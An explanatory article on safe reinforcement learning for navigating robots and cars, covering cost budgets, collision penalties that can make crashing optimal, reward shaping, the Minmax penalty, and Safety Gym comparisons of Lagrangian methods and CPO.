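# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation: penalties, conflicting constraints and the limits of exploration

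## What safe reinforcement learning asks of a navigating agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent is a program that makes a series of decisions, and the reward is a number that a human designer attaches to outcomes. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei list Go, StarCraft and Dota among the games where the method has produced superhuman play, and self-driving cars and surgical robots among the machines it might control. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent such agents from causing harm, both during training and afterwards.

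### A robot crosses a room

A delivery robot might have to carry a parcel across a room with people in it. Several times a second, its sensors measure its *state*, which consists of its position, its speed, and its distances to the goal and the nearest people. The robot then takes an *action*, such as setting its wheel speed and steering angle. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns each state into an action. After each action, the robot receives a reward, for example 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 otherwise.

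One attempt at the crossing is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Most methods shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a delivery after 20 steps adds about 8.2 to the return, and a delivery after 40 steps adds about 6.7. Suppose the 20-step route runs between the people and the 40-step route follows the wall. Training will favour the route through the people, because the two returns differ only by delivery time, and a bump that does not delay the parcel does not change the return.

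Many methods improve the policy by following a *policy gradient*. The robot runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates how the expected return would change if each weight in the policy network changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that raises the return. This makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than usual. The algorithm often trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the usual return from a given state onward under the current policy.

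### Why trial and error is awkward

None of this works unless the robot engages in *exploration*, sometimes taking actions that do not look best on present knowledge. A robot that has only ever driven between the people cannot learn the value of the wall route. The simplest scheme picks a random action on a small fraction of steps. Early in training, nearly every action is exploration in some sense, because the policy network starts with random weights. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting actions are unpredictable and often unsafe.

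A bad guess in a video game loses some points, but a bad guess by a physical machine can break the machine or other things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) drew this contrast and listed "safe exploration" as one of five practical research problems about accidents. Its example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers already had a partial solution, which was to hard-code ways to avoid known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter can override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought that this works when there are only a few ways to fail and the designers know them all, but doubted that it would work for a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

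Most researchers instead let the agent crash in a simulator, where it hurts nobody. But Amodei and colleagues expected some real-world exploration to remain necessary, because simulators don't reproduce everything. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give driving in mixed traffic as a task where agents must collect data on the road. Some companies already fine-tune their software on data from cars in public use, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). In the two accidents that paper discusses, the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the probable cause more to a lack of adequate safety measures than to the technical failures, and a better learning algorithm would not have supplied those measures.

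OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, describes the goal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. But an agent without prior knowledge has to explore to learn which behaviour is safe, a dilemma that *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) sets out. The robot therefore needs some warning before it hits anyone, whether from knowledge the designer builds in, experience in a simulator, or a signal for coming too close.

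### A budget for unsafe events

The standard way to write the problem down keeps harm in a separate account. Besides the reward, the robot receives a *cost*, for instance 1 at every step on which it touches a person and 0 otherwise. The *constrained Markov decision process* is then the following problem:

maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to: E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and E is the average over the episodes the policy could produce, which vary because people move and the robot's starting place changes. The number d is the *cost budget*, which the designer chooses. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formulate driving through an intersection this way and train one critic to estimate future reward and a separate critic for each kind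 of cost.

The discount factor deserves more attention than it usually gets when it is applied to costs. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts for only 0.37 of a collision at the start, though it is presumably just as harmful to the person hit. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues add up the costs without discounting them.

The older approach subtracts a penalty from the reward and maximises the total. Suppose that the short route between the people leads to one step of contact in one delivery out of ten. If the penalty for contact is p, the short route is worth roughly 8.2 − 0.1p, against 6.7 for the wall, so the robot changes route when p passes about 15. A designer who picked 10 gets a robot that bumps into people. The trouble is that nobody knew the figure of one in ten before the robot had tried the route. Ray and colleagues make this objection in general form: a designer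 cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the safety she wants, and while too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, too severe a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that a fixed penalty, even one that gives a safe policy in the end, does nothing to secure safety during training. With a constraint the designer would set d = 0.01, one step of contact per hundred deliveries on average, and the short route would be out of bounds however much time it saved. (Many algorithms still solve the constrained problem with a penalty inside, a Lagrange multiplier, but training adjusts its size.)

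A designer who uses constraints must still specify what counts as harm. If her safety function counts collisions with people but omits glass doors, the robot may drive into glass doors without violating its constraint. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constrained learning merely moves the problem of specifying the right goal from one function to another. They reply that a separate safety function should at least be easier to reuse. "Do not strike a human" applies to a robot whatever it is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They offer this as a conjecture, and it seems reasonable, but reuse does not solve the problem of hazards the designer forgot.

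### Average safety and safety at every step

The constraint above limits average cost, and robots with very different patterns of contact can have the same average. One robot might brush against somebody for a single step on every delivery, while another makes 99 clean deliveries and pushes a person along for 100 steps on the hundredth. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 1 per delivery. The chance of any contact during a delivery is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second.

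So a limit on expected cost and a limit on the chance of an accident are different requirements, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress. A simple inequality connects them:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

If a robot averages no more than 0.01 unsafe steps per delivery, at most 1% of its deliveries can contain one. But a robot can meet that 1% limit and still exceed the 0.01 average. If it takes 100 unsafe steps in one delivery out of a hundred and none in the rest, it averages one unsafe step per delivery, a hundred times the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often limit the average anyway, although this is overcautious, because a limit on the probability is hard to handle directly.

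A stricter version requires the cost to stay below its limit at every step with probability 1, rather than only on average or with a small chance of exceeding it. According to Wachi and colleagues, researchers use this form where a single error is intolerable even during learning, as in planetary exploration or medical treatment.

Most experiments use the average, and their budgets are often well above zero. Li and colleagues allow a cost of 10 per episode in their navigation tasks, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still incur a cost of 10 in an ordinary episode. That is fine for comparing algorithms, but to judge a delivery robot we would also need to know what that cost consisted of.

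### Safe when, and safe where

The claim that a method is safe can answer any of three questions:

- How many people does the robot hit while it is learning?
- Does the finished robot hit people in the room where it learned?
- Does it hit people in a different room?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. The robot could hit people for weeks during training and still learn to navigate safely around them. It could also learn at walking pace under close supervision without hitting anyone, then fail at a blind corner in a corridor.

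Accidents during training are easy to leave out of the results. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* observes that many benchmark comparisons look only at the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues also record the average cost per step over the whole of training. Even a small average can mean many unsafe steps. At 0.001 per step, a robot that trains for a million steps has had a thousand unsafe ones, if each counts as 1. Li and colleagues hold that the same budget d should apply while the agent gathers data and when researchers test it. They point out that this is not automatic if the agent gathers data with a different policy that explores more than the one it is learning. Mestres and colleagues say that standard reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantees in either phase, and that the usual algorithms for constrained problems generally do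 not guarantee that the policy stays within its limits throughout learning.

Most studies test the finished policy in the environment where it trained, and how much this proves depends on how varied the training was. Ray and colleagues shuffle the obstacles at the start of every episode, which stops the agent from memorising a path, but they do not reserve any layouts for testing. A low cost in their tasks is good evidence that the cost will also be low in other rooms of the same kind.

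To check whether a policy works in a new kind of room, researchers need a *zero-shot test*, which runs it in an unfamiliar environment without further training. Amodei and colleagues treated unfamiliar environments as a separate problem from safe exploration. Habits that worked for their example cleaning robot in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and a learning system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly while still assigning high confidence to its decisions.

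*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts a pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path in real road scenes, then compares what six recent driving models plan with and without the obstacle. The models build on large vision-language or video models, and models of this type score very well on the usual benchmarks, which consist mostly of uneventful driving. Most of the six barely changed their plans when the obstacle was added. In the most favourable case, a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, the best model still planned a collision 62% of the time. A high score on ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid a person in its path. Policies trained under a cost budget, which the study did not test, might do better.

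### Three things called conflict

Researchers also use the word "conflict" for three different situations.

*Reward against cost.* A car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic will arrive sooner if it accepts smaller gaps, but it is also more likely to be hit, so this policy change raises both expected reward and expected cost. Other changes, such as smoother steering, may save time and reduce risk together. While the car is comfortably within its cost budget, it can accept a slightly smaller gap, but the conflict becomes pressing once the budget is used up.

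Safety constraints can conflict with each other. Lian and colleagues describe a car with a cyclist cutting in ahead and another vehicle tailgating aggressively behind. Braking hard protects the cyclist but risks a rear collision, while braking gently reduces that risk but endangers the cyclist. The conflict would exist even if the car received no reward for reaching its destination. An action such as braking moderately and early may still be safe on both sides, but a policy that reacts to one danger at a time could easily miss it.

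*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a case in which another vehicle swerves into a car's path and every course open to the car ends in a crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) takes the term from Fraichard and Asama, who define it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does.

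A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rate that Theodoridis and colleagues use to identify unavoidable collisions, needs 7.7 metres to stop from 40 km/h. At that speed, an obstacle half a second ahead is 5.6 metres away. If there is no room to steer round it, the car will hit it at about 21 km/h even if it reacts instantly, and the only remaining decision is how to make the impact less severe.

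When the crash becomes unavoidable, the car has not yet touched anything, so it has broken no constraint. Yang and colleagues point out that satisfying the constraints at one step does not ensure that any action will satisfy them later. The same car would have stopped in time if it had been travelling below about 29 km/h. The policy could therefore sometimes have prevented the crash by choosing a lower speed several seconds earlier, when nothing was in the way, but in other cases the other driver left it no chance to do so.

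## Collision penalties that made crashing the better choice

A car comes up behind a broken-down van that blocks its lane, with no room to steer round it. A human driver would wait, but a car trained by reinforcement learning may drive into the van, because that can be the correct decision under its reward function. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) opens with this case, drawn from a 2023 analysis of badly designed driving rewards by Knox and colleagues. The reward function penalizes the car for every moment without progress, but only once for a collision. If the van stays long enough, the total penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for crashing.

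### The price of waiting

Suppose that waiting costs 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting forever then costs

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

A crash incurs a penalty of P and ends the episode, which also ends the penalties for waiting. If P is below 10, ramming the van is the optimal policy, and a learning algorithm that learns to do so is working properly. The threshold is as low as 10 only because future penalties are discounted. Without discounting, the penalties for a thousand steps of waiting would add up to 100, and any fixed P would be too small if the wait were long enough.

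*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) turns this comparison into a general rule. If the penalty keeps the most that any dangerous action could earn below the least that the agent could earn by staying safe forever, an optimal policy never takes a dangerous action. The least it could earn by staying safe is r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward for a safe step, and this minimum is −10 in the blocked lane. The proof requires that the agent can always stay safe after a safe action, and that a dangerous action leads to an accident within a known number of steps.

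Jeng and Chiang (2023), in *End-to-End Autonomous Navigation Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem while trying to stop a wheeled robot from moving too slowly. If the robot receives a reward at every step that grows as it nears its target, it collects more reward by taking more steps. On a straight track of ten intervals, a robot that covers one interval per step collects 55 in total, and a robot that covers two collects 30. Jeng and Chiang therefore used a "survival penalty", which subtracts the robot's distance from the target at every step, so that the slow robot scores −55 and the fast one −30.

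But a crash also ends the journey early. A robot that hit something on its first step along this track would have lost only 10 points before the crash penalty, so if that penalty were below 20, it would score better than the fast robot that arrived. The penalties added up to more in Jeng and Chiang's actual tasks. Even a well-trained robot scored about −180 for turning round completely in open space, while the extra penalty for a failed mission was 10. Jeng and Chiang warn that the agent can easily settle on a short path into an obstacle. They didn't want to add a huge crash penalty either, because a sudden large penalty can make the calculations unstable.

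Their remedy is to change what follows a crash in the stored records from which their two algorithms learn. Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When an episode ends in a collision, they replace its final "next state" with the first state of the following episode. The critic then treats the crash as a return to the start, with the penalties of another journey still to come. In the blocked lane, a crash would bring a penalty of P, followed one step later by the penalty of 10 for waiting, which is discounted to 9.9. The total would be P + 9.9, so waiting would be the better choice for any P above 0.1.

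This works as long as the new start is no better than the place where the robot crashed. A robot stuck in a dead end could still gain from crashing if the next episode began closer to its target.

Jeng and Chiang tested the trained robots in simulated open space, a car park, a junction and an area with three obstacles. Robots trained with TD3, the newer of the two algorithms, succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and those trained with DDPG succeeded in 64% to 98%. All of them learned with linked episodes, so we can't tell how much the linking helped.

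### A penalty that suits the expert

Making P enormous causes a problem because the same penalty also determines what the car does while it still drives badly.

Take a car at a junction, where getting through a gap in the traffic is worth 10 and waiting forever still costs 10. If the car crashes with probability q, trying the gap is worth 10(1 − q) − qP. It should go if

P < 20/q − 10

For a novice that crashes 40% of the time, going has an expected return of 6 − 0.4P, which is better than waiting forever only if P is below 40. For a skilled driver that crashes 2% of the time, going is better at any P below 990. With P = 100, the expected return from going is 7.8 for the skilled driver and −34 for the novice, so the novice waits. Random exploratory actions may still push it into the junction occasionally, but it gets little of the practice that would lower its crash rate.

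A penalty between 10 and 40 would get both cars moving and save the van, but it would be a poor measure of how bad a crash is. At P = 30, a car whose only alternative is to wait forever should accept any crash risk below 50%.

One way to avoid this problem is to teach the agent its task first and penalise it later. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparison agents that receive a fixed penalty of 1 or 1000 for each step outside the safe region. The penalised drone started from a policy that could already follow its flight path, "to avoid poor initial exploration". Presumably that policy had learned without regard to the safe region, which is acceptable in a simulator. Another option is to raise the penalty gradually during training, as a Lagrange multiplier does.

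### Charging for danger before contact

A collision penalty is *sparse*, meaning that it gives the agent no information until it crashes. A car that stops ten centimetres short of a pedestrian receives the same reward as one that stops comfortably, unless some other term separates them. The car therefore has to crash to learn, and probably in many slightly different ways. A safer policy also produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes the estimate of danger worse and in turn undermines the policy's safety. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

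A *dense* penalty charges for danger before contact. Abouelazm and colleagues add one to a reward that already has several parts:

- The car earns up to 1 per step for progress along its route.
- It pays 1 whenever it breaks a traffic rule.
- Smaller charges discourage it from leaving the lane centre, departing from a speed of 4 metres per second, or steering and braking harshly.
- At the end of an episode it receives 50 for reaching the goal, or 25 if it arrives too far to one side. It loses 50 for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on its speed.

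Running out of time carries no penalty, so the car need not take a bad gap to beat a deadline. A stationary car loses 0.125 per step for being below its desired speed. If the discount factor is 0.99, that adds up to 12.5 if the car waits forever, while the gentlest collision loses it 25. Ramming the van therefore seems worse than waiting even without the dense penalty, so the dense penalty is justified only if it gives earlier warning.

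It charges the car for being too close to whichever vehicle or obstacle presents the greatest risk. One component uses fixed clearances of 2 metres ahead and half a metre to the side. Another uses the distance the car would need to stop in a bad case, a calculation that Abouelazm and colleagues adapt from an existing framework called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They suppose that the car accelerates as hard as it can during a reaction time ρ, then brakes only moderately:

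clearance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

With their settings (ρ = 0.3 s, acceleration a = 6 m/s² and braking b = 4 m/s²), a car travelling at v = 4 m/s needs 5.7 metres. If it is following another car, the formula subtracts that car's stopping distance under hard braking, which is 1 metre at the same speed.

The penalty decreases with distance. For an obstacle straight ahead at a gap g, with a desired clearance r, it is [1 + (g/r)²]⁻⁴, which equals 1 at contact, 0.41 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second component uses the estimated time to collision instead of distance, and is zero when that time exceeds 7 seconds.

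Abouelazm and colleagues trained their agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, on seven junctions without traffic lights, and tested them on three junctions not used in training. The agents used a camera image and a laser scan to choose a target speed and a position in the lane, and a conventional planner and controller then drove the car. The agents had the same network and amount of training, and differed only in their rewards. The table gives the results at maximum traffic and at half that level.

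| Traffic | How the episode ended | Progress and traffic rules | Adding driving style and comfort | Adding the risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Success | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Half | Collision | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Half | Off the road | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Full | Success | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Full | Collision | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Full | Off the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

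The risk penalty reduced collisions without slowing the car much. In full traffic, the car averaged 2.78 metres per second with the penalty and 2.91 without it. Abouelazm and colleagues report an average decrease in collisions of 21%, which matches the average gap in percentage points between the last two columns when their intermediate traffic level is included.

However, some of the avoided collisions seem to have become departures from the road. In full traffic, collisions fell by 24 percentage points, but collisions and road departures combined fell by only 11, from 62.7% to 51.6%. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off, but a car that has an accident at about half of busy junctions is not ready for traffic. They also compared their penalty only with rewards that had no warning term. Earlier researchers had tried simpler penalties for near misses and short times to collision,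 and it is unclear whether the more elaborate version is better.

A robot beside a wall isn't in danger if it is about to drive away. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) therefore penalises what the policy would do near an obstacle, using rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". Here "close" means that the front laser reading is below 5% of its scale, and the rule applies whatever the direction of the goal.

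When the robot enters a state to which a rule applies, the algorithm samples other states that meet the rule's condition and runs the policy network on each. The *violation* is the fraction of these states in which the policy picks the forbidden action. If driving forward is forbidden and the policy picks it in 81 of 100 sampled states, the violation is 0.81, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this number from the reward. The penalty can therefore reflect bad decisions in states the robot has never visited. If the robot has a collision that the rules didn't cover, the algorithm creates a new rule from the robot's action and a small region around its state at the time.

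A formal verification program can compute the violation exactly, but it took over two and a half minutes on average. Estimating it from a hundred samples took about 0.05 seconds, with an average error of 0.69%. Marchesini and colleagues used sampling during training and the exact method to inspect the finished policies.

The simulated robots trained among obstacles they could drive through. Doing so added to their cost, but the shortcut could still be worthwhile. They were then tested, without further training, in a larger arena with obstacles of different shapes. Robots with no safety penalty reached 10.0 goals on average at a cost of 52.0. An ordinary collision penalty gave 6.4 goals at a cost of 25.5, or about 4.0 per goal. The violation penalty did better on both measures, with 7.7 goals at a cost of 17.9, or about 2.3 per goal. A Lagrangian method, which enforces a cost budget, kept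 the cost almost as low at 18.2 but reached only 2.5 goals.

The exact inspection was less flattering. Among fixed obstacles, the policies trained with the violation penalty still drove forward in 23% of the region where the front rule forbids it, compared with 27% for the ordinary penalty. The method also depends on designers who know the robot well enough to write the rules, and Marchesini and colleagues say that camera images would need further research. (Where a safety filter is already watching for danger, the designer can instead charge the agent for each correction, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) does.)

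### Shaping without changing the best policy

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards so that an agent learns faster. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and every step from s to s′ earns an additional

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these additions over an episode, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

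Suppose a delivery robot's potential is −5 near a person and 0 elsewhere. The robot receives a shaping reward of −4.95 when it comes close and 5 when it moves away. This gives it an early warning, but the two rewards cancel after discounting, so there is no net penalty for passing near people. The robot also receives the 5 if it hits the person and the episode ends. For the car in the blocked lane with a crash penalty of 5, ramming was the best policy before shaping and would remain so under any potential. Potential-based shaping is useful when the crash penalty is already the right size and the agent only needs to learn about it sooner.

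Most safety penalties are instead meant to change the optimal policy, because the designer fears that the current one is dangerous. No later reward offsets the risk penalty of Abouelazm and colleagues, so a car that drives close to others gets a lower return even if it never crashes. Marchesini and colleagues note that a penalty will change the optimal policy in navigation, since a safe policy goes around obstacles. This means the size of the penalty matters again. A dense penalty that is too large could keep a robot from going through a passable doorway.

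### Letting the agent work out the penalty

If designers guess penalties badly, an algorithm might set them better. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case that reward alone can suffice for safety. They appeal to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. They also share the objection that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward.

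They ask for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the rewards of the task. "As safe as possible" means that no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their answer, the *Minmax penalty*, is the following reward for entering an unsafe state:

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the *diameter*, is the longest expected time to finish, over all policies and states. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of finishing safely.

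In the simplest example, a safe goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. Each step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state is penalised no more than an ordinary step, the agent goes there, because a total of −1 is better than −2. Here D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −2, and any heavier penalty sends the agent to the safe goal. If actions sometimes fail and C drops to 0.5, the penalty doubles even before D changes. Each crash needs a heavier penalty because a better policy now prevents fewer of them.

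According to the 2023 theorem, the Minmax penalty is an exact boundary between heavier penalties, which make optimal policies safe, and lighter ones, which make them unsafe. In a revised *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claim only lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. They also show that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in every case.

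In practice, the agent takes a shortcut by recording the lowest and highest values it has seen among its rewards and its critic's estimates, and using the difference as the penalty. If these values have ranged from −4 to 6, entering an unsafe state gives a reward of −10. The records start at zero, so the penalty is small for the first crashes and grows as the range widens. This should penalize the novice at the junction less harshly than a fixed 100, though it does not prevent the early crashes. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) also use the difference between the highest and lowest estimates as the penalty, and stress that this adds no settings to tune.

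A possible drawback is that the gap between the records can only widen. If the agent keeps entering states from which a crash is certain, the lowest estimate falls towards the current penalty, which widens the gap and makes the next penalty larger. A car that other drivers sometimes hit through no fault of its own might eventually get a penalty large enough to stop it driving.

The 2023 experiments began with a small grid containing a goal, a wall and a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when actions became less reliable. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach goals among obstacles in a modified Safety Gym task, where any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse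 and colleagues compared a standard algorithm, two constrained algorithms with a cost budget of zero, and the standard algorithm with the Minmax penalty. The constrained algorithms learned short, risky routes and kept crashing fairly often. The Minmax agent crashed far less but also collected less reward, partly because the task rewards moving straight towards the goal.

Reward alone succeeds here, but under favourable conditions. The theory covers only accidents that end the episode, and treats them all as equally bad. The paper itself mentions that breaking a vase should not count the same as hitting a baby. Its definition of safety also leaves no room for acceptable risk. In the 2024 version, the agent solves its task "when doing so does not compromise safety". If our skilled driver could end its trip by parking at the kerb, it would do so rather than accept a 2% chance of crashing.

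The theorem doesn't cover the blocked lane, because it compares only policies that are certain to end the episode. Waiting forever never ends it, so if the van never moves and the car cannot turn back, every policy left to compare ends in a crash. The designer would have to add a safe way to end the episode, such as calling for help after a time limit.

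## Safety Gym: replacing a fixed penalty with a cost budget

A designer can set a cost budget and let the training algorithm find a penalty that meets it, instead of choosing the penalty herself. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms of this kind. Ray and colleagues, who built it, also tested several algorithms. The simplest method for enforcing a budget kept the robots close to it, but they lost most of their performance. A more sophisticated method exceeded the budget.

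### The robots and their hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and drives forwards or backwards on a flat surface. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Each robot can have any of three tasks. In Goal it travels to a marked spot, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a marked spot. A new target appears after each success. On the way, the robot may meet five kinds of trouble:

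- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not enter.
- Vases are small blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles.
- Gremlins are moving objects that it must keep clear of.
- Wrong buttons look much like the right one.

The robot detects each kind of object with a separate simulated laser sensor, so it never has to identify what it detects. Every combination of robot and task comes in an empty version for debugging, a version with some unsafe objects and a crowded version. Excluding the empty versions, there are 18 environments.

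The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe contact, whether the robot hits a gremlin or enters a circle. Safety Gym sets no budget. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot can be in unsafe contact for 2.5% of an episode and still stay within the budget.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian* methods in the comparison train the robot on its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes λ as follows:

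λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

J_C is the average cost per episode in the batch, d is the budget, and α sets how fast λ changes. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.01 and d is 25.

| Average cost of the batch | Difference from budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +35 | 0.35 |
| 50 | +25 | 0.60 |
| 30 | +5 | 0.65 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.60 |
| 15 | −10 | 0.50 |

In effect, λ is a running total of how far the cost has exceeded the budget in past batches. In the last row the robot is well within its budget, yet its penalty weight is higher than it was after the first batch, when the cost was 60. Training therefore keeps pushing the robot towards caution, and the cost falls further below the budget than it needs to. If the cost stayed at 15, λ would take another five batches to reach zero, and until then the robot would be giving up reward for safety that the budget does not require.

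The same delay then occurs in the other direction. Once λ is small, the robot takes more risks, and λ does not rise again until the cost exceeds 25. The cost can therefore swing above and below the budget for a long time.

Changing α does not obviously help. With α = 0.001, the same five costs would raise λ to only 0.065, which may be too little to reduce the cost at all. With α = 0.1, λ would reach 6.5, and the robot might stop moving.

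### What a budget can do that a fixed weight cannot

Suppose a robot has only two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 50, and the slow one earns 4 at no cost. Under a budget of 25, the best policy is to toss a coin before each trip to choose the route, which earns 7 on average at an average cost of 25.

With a fixed penalty weight w, the fast route scores 10 − 50w and the slow route scores 4. The robot always takes the fast route if w is below 0.12 and the slow one if w is above 0.12. At exactly 0.12, every mixture of the two routes scores 4, so an even split scores no better than any other. The robot therefore won't learn to choose its route by coin toss under any fixed weight.

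A Lagrange multiplier can produce the right average cost during training without finding the right policy. If λ starts at 0 with α = 0.01, the robot takes the fast route, and the cost of 50 raises λ to 0.25. The slow route is then better, and its cost of 0 brings λ back to 0. If the policy switched completely at every update, the average cost over training would be 25, but the finished robot would use whichever route the policy preferred when training stopped.

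The coin-tossing robot meets its budget, but half its trips still have a cost of 50. Someone who gets in its way on one of those trips is not protected by its safe trips on other days.

Most robots have routes in between. If a middle route earned a reward of 8 at a cost of 25, any fixed weight between 0.08 and 0.16 would select it. The advantage of a budget is then practical, because the designer can set it at 25 without knowing the routes' rewards. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget can be set at that point, whereas a fixed weight rewards every further reduction equally.

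### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, one of the three authors of the benchmark, had introduced a different method with other colleagues in 2017. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO, calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so it has no running total to work off. An update goes like this:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes, from which the algorithm estimates the average cost and how reward and cost would change with each weight in the policy network.
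2. The algorithm looks for the new policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost within the budget. It considers only policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. This neighbourhood is the *trust region*, and predictions based on the current policy's experience become unreliable outside it.
3. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, the algorithm ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most.

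CPO can take a robot over its budget because it predicts cost by drawing a straight line from the current policy. If the predictions were exact, a robot that started within its budget would stay there. Suppose a robot's expected cost is 0.2x² when it cuts corners by x centimetres. At 10 cm the cost is 20 and rises by 4 per centimetre, so the straight line allows another 1.25 cm before the cost reaches the budget of 25, but the true cost at that point is 25.3.

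The next update would correct most of that error, but noise can cause larger errors. Each batch for Point and Car contained 30 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the average of 30 episodes will typically be off by about 9, so CPO may predict a cost of 20 for a policy that has a true cost of 29.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which also limit how much the policy changes in one update. They ran two versions each of PPO and TRPO, one without cost information and one with a Lagrange multiplier. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to plain PPO. "Excess" is how much the final policy's cost exceeded 25.

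| Algorithm | Return | Excess over budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess but lost two thirds or more of the return. CPO kept much more of the return because it was still well over budget. Its failure to meet the budget surprised Ray and colleagues, since it contradicted the 2017 results. They attribute the failure to approximation errors, though they did not determine which approximation was responsible, and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO used, and they caution that their hand-tuned settings may not show any of the algorithms at its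 best.

The averages combine very different results for different robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of plain PPO's return with Point, 37% with Car and 5% with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO and TRPO could teach Doggo to walk, but none of the constrained algorithms taught it to walk safely, possibly because it had too little practice.

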